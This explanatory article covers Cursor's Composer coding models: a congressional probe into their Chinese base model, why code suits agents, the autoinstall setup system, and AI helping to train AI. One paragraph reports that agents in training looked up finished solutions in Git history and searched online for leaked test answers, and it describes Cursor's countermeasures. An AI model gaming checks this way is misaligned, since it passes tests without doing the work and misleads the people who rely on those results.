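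On 29 April two House committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb to ask why they had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published their findings on 20 November, after receiving documents and briefings from Anysphere. In the foreword, the chairmen warned that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. Composer 2's launch fits that description. The committees wrote that its base became public "only after an independent developer identified the underlying model" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*). Bot Mutiny read about 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation that any of the companies had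 broken the law.

Bot Mutiny also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. It is unclear whether Composer has this fault, and tests that only check whether code works would be unlikely to reveal it.

Anysphere told the committees that it would look into giving up Chinese open-weight models, citing "geopolitical risk". Constantin (2026) writes in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that CNBC reported this first, from an advance copy. Constantin notes that the company has not made a decision or set a timetable, and did not respond to CNBC's request for comment. The statement came three months after Rush left, so it isn't evidence of his views.

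A phase-out would affect both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, since Cursor built both on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 appears to be the latest in the series. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor and SpaceX have worked together on Grok models since the sale. These models are an obvious replacement, and OpenAI's decision to withdraw its own models gives Cursor more reason to want one. It is uncertain whether there will be another Composer model.

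## What does Rush say coding agents mean for programmers and for the pace of AI progress?

Rush has written much more about how to train coding agents than about what they mean for programmers' jobs or how fast AI will advance. His emphasis on speed when the first Composer launched suggests he pictured an agent working alongside a developer, since speed matters most when someone is waiting for the result. His complaint that benchmark tasks are over-specified also suggests this, because it implies that real requests leave a lot unsaid. He does not appear to have published a forecast of when AI will match human programmers or any statement about the risks of advanced AI.

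He discussed some of these questions in an 85-minute interview with Shwartz-Ziv and Roush on their AI research podcast, *The Information Bottleneck*. The episode came out on 15 April 2026 and also appears on PodRocket. The subjects listed in the hosts' summary include why code suits agents, whether engineers now just "babysit" models, how to check agents' work, and whether progress will continue and spread beyond code. The hosts credit Rush with "both optimism and skepticism" but don't say in the summary what he was optimistic or sceptical about.

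Cursor's practice and statements by Rush's colleagues give fuller answers. They reflect the company's thinking while Rush worked there, though he may not have agreed with all of it.

### Why code suits agents

An agent can run its code and often find out within seconds whether it works. Few other kinds of work can be checked so quickly and easily. *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), the written version of a talk by Rush's colleague Lee Robinson, gives the example of a missing function that adds up a shopping cart. One test checks that two items at 1,250 cents and one at 300 total 2,800 cents. The agent can write the function in any way that passes the tests. The same check works in training and in everyday use.

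Mistakes in code are also easy to contain. During training, Cursor can save and copy the whole virtual machine an agent is working on, including its memory, and it filters the agent's internet traffic to limit any effect on the outside world. If an agent were learning to treat patients or negotiate contracts, its mistakes could not be undone by restoring a saved copy.

These advantages could make coding a poor guide to AI progress in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures of AI ability, apparently beginning in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Epoch AI wanted more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

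### What agents leave to the developer

Robinson said that the vast majority of Cursor's revenue now comes from agents, although many people still associate the company with code completion. According to Cursor's team report, developers now use agents more to run long commands, monitor experiments and analyse data.

The developer still has to decide what the agent should do, and much of Cursor's testing concerns how well the agent follows that decision. Alongside CursorBench, the company tests how a model handles ambiguous prompts, whether it obeys the user's rules, whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question, and how it responds when someone interrupts it mid-task. Most failures in these areas would not show up in a check that only runs the finished code.

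Robinson described the related problem of when an agent should object. Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete a database table that another program still reads. Most people would want a warning, but a developer who has already confirmed the deletion would find a second one annoying. Users also differ in how much questioning they want, so no single setting will suit everyone.

Coding agents are also weak at investigating failures in live software. Cursor built tests from real incidents, giving the model the logs, Slack discussions and documents available around the time, and checking whether it reached the same diagnosis or fix as the engineers. Robinson said that many models still struggle with this. The information is scattered, and much of it isn't code.

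Someone also has to check that a good result is genuine. Robinson reported that agents in training had looked for the finished solution in a project's Git history, the record of its past versions, and had searched online for copies of public tests that gave away the answers. Cursor now hides the history during a test and limits which websites the agent can reach. Developers who rely on agents face a milder version of this problem, because code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

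Cursor is trying to reduce how much of this supervision people do. According to Robinson, one team works on automating the launching, reviewing and "babysitting" of research runs, and everyone on the machine-learning team can direct a fleet of agents from Slack. If something blocks the work, an agent can message or page the researcher. Robinson gave the example of losing six hours to an outage that nobody had noticed. These alerts should work well for outages, which are easy to detect, but they are less useful when an agent makes a mistake it doesn't detect, because nothing then prompts it to alert anyone.

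The tasks people still do limit how much agents can speed up a project. As a hypothetical example, suppose a product takes 100 hours to release: 40 for writing code and 60 for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls to 64 hours, so the team can release about 56% more in the same time. Even if coding were instant, 60 hours of work would remain. The amount of code agents write is therefore a poor measure of how much more programmers achieve.

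### How Composer 1.5 helped to train Composer 2

Cursor has also used its agents to help build their successors. The best-documented case is autoinstall, a system that prepares software projects for reinforcement learning. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, by Jain, Warner and Zhai, explains how it works. Rush is not a co-author.

A freshly downloaded project often won't run until someone has installed the right libraries and supplied missing parts, such as a database. If the project is broken at the start of training, the model wastes effort on repairs or fails whatever it does, which teaches it nothing. So Cursor had Composer 1.5 set up projects for Composer 2 in advance:

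1. An agent explores the project, reading its instructions and build files and trying some common commands. It then proposes ten commands that should work once the setup is right, and describes the output they should give. Most of them install something, run tests or start a program.
2. A second agent gets the project in its original state, along with three of the ten commands, and tries to make them work.
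3. The system runs the three commands and compares the output with the first agent's description. If anything is wrong, the second step starts again. After five unsuccessful tries, Cursor discards the project.

The second agent often has to improvise, for example by creating placeholder images, fake database tables or stand-ins for outside services. In one experiment, Cursor tried the system on Celo, a large blockchain project with sparse instructions. The first agent searched the project's documentation website for more commands and included a small demonstration program among its targets. The second found that it also needed a toolkit called Foundry and read Foundry's documentation online. It failed to start the demonstration program on its first try, but on the second it invented a user account that let the program run.

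The division of labour is sensible, because an agent that chose its own targets could pick easy ones. But the check is fairly loose. If nine of the ten commands would work in a finished setup and Cursor picked three at random, all three would pass 70% of the time and the fault would go unnoticed. Repeated tries let more projects pass. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each independent try would succeed within five tries about 92% of the time.

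Discarding the failures means that Composer 2 never trains on projects Composer 1.5 couldn't set up, so its training leans towards software the older model could already handle. Jain and colleagues give no success rate and no comparison with setting projects up by hand, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

They expect the next round to go better because Composer 2 scored well above Composer 1.5 on Terminal-Bench, which includes setup tasks. They also expect past models to help manage training runs, prepare data and tune the design of future models.

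Cursor also used older Composer models to choose the base model for Composer 2. It looked for tasks that the older models could finish only by reading a library's source code or searching the web. It turned these cases into questions and used a web-searching agent to check the answers. A candidate base model that could answer from memory had useful knowledge that the older models lacked.

By the time of Robinson's talk, smaller models derived from Composer 2.5 were judging other models' work and supplying rewards for training. If a stronger model makes a better judge, each generation can improve the training of the next. This could also pass on errors, since a judge that fails to detect a certain kind of bad code will reward its successor for writing it.

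These examples show that AI already does some of the work of building AI, such as preparing training projects, but they don't show that it can decide how to train a better model. People designed autoinstall, decided what would count as success and chose the model's overall goals. Robinson said that researchers still need judgement about which problems matter, and that automating the monotonous work gives them more time for difficult ideas.

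### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Robinson expects the process to accelerate. He said more computing power lets Cursor run several large training efforts and many experiments at once, while better models improve the work inside each one. He called the smartest model in the system a bottleneck, because the models derived from it improve when it does. His forecast is plausible and he knows the work well, but he gave no measurement of how much faster Cursor's research had become.

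It is still uncertain how much AI is speeding up AI research in general. Benchmark scores have risen quickly, but it is unclear how much faster this makes real work, because fitting a new tool into a team's routine causes delays. Most of the benchmarks also test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them.

Autoinstall alone is therefore weak evidence of faster research. A lab could automate much of its coding and setup without improving its models much faster if the slow part is deciding what to try or waiting for experiments to finish.

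### Longer tasks

The Composer 2 team expected further progress. In its March 2026 report, Cursor wrote that the results were encouraging for further scaling, which means training with more computing power, more data or larger models. The team thought Composer 2 was probably smaller than rival models of similar ability, and saw considerable room to improve its design and training methods. The team also said the model often fell short in intelligence or coherence.

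This is a team paper, so it is only indirect evidence of what Rush expects. His view that reinforcement learning was teaching Composer 2 new ways to solve problems is better evidence. If he is right, more of that training could give agents new abilities as well as make their existing ones more reliable.

The team also expected agents to move from quick, interactive requests to jobs that would take a person hours, and planned to adapt its training to these longer jobs. It cited a March 2025 paper on time horizons by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

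METR estimated that the longest time horizon was then about an hour, and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. The team therefore had good reason to expect longer tasks.

Developers still need to check a model's work as its time horizon grows. By definition, a model with an eight-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. A developer who hands over a task of that length therefore needs a reliable way to tell whether the model succeeded, and checking may itself take a long time.
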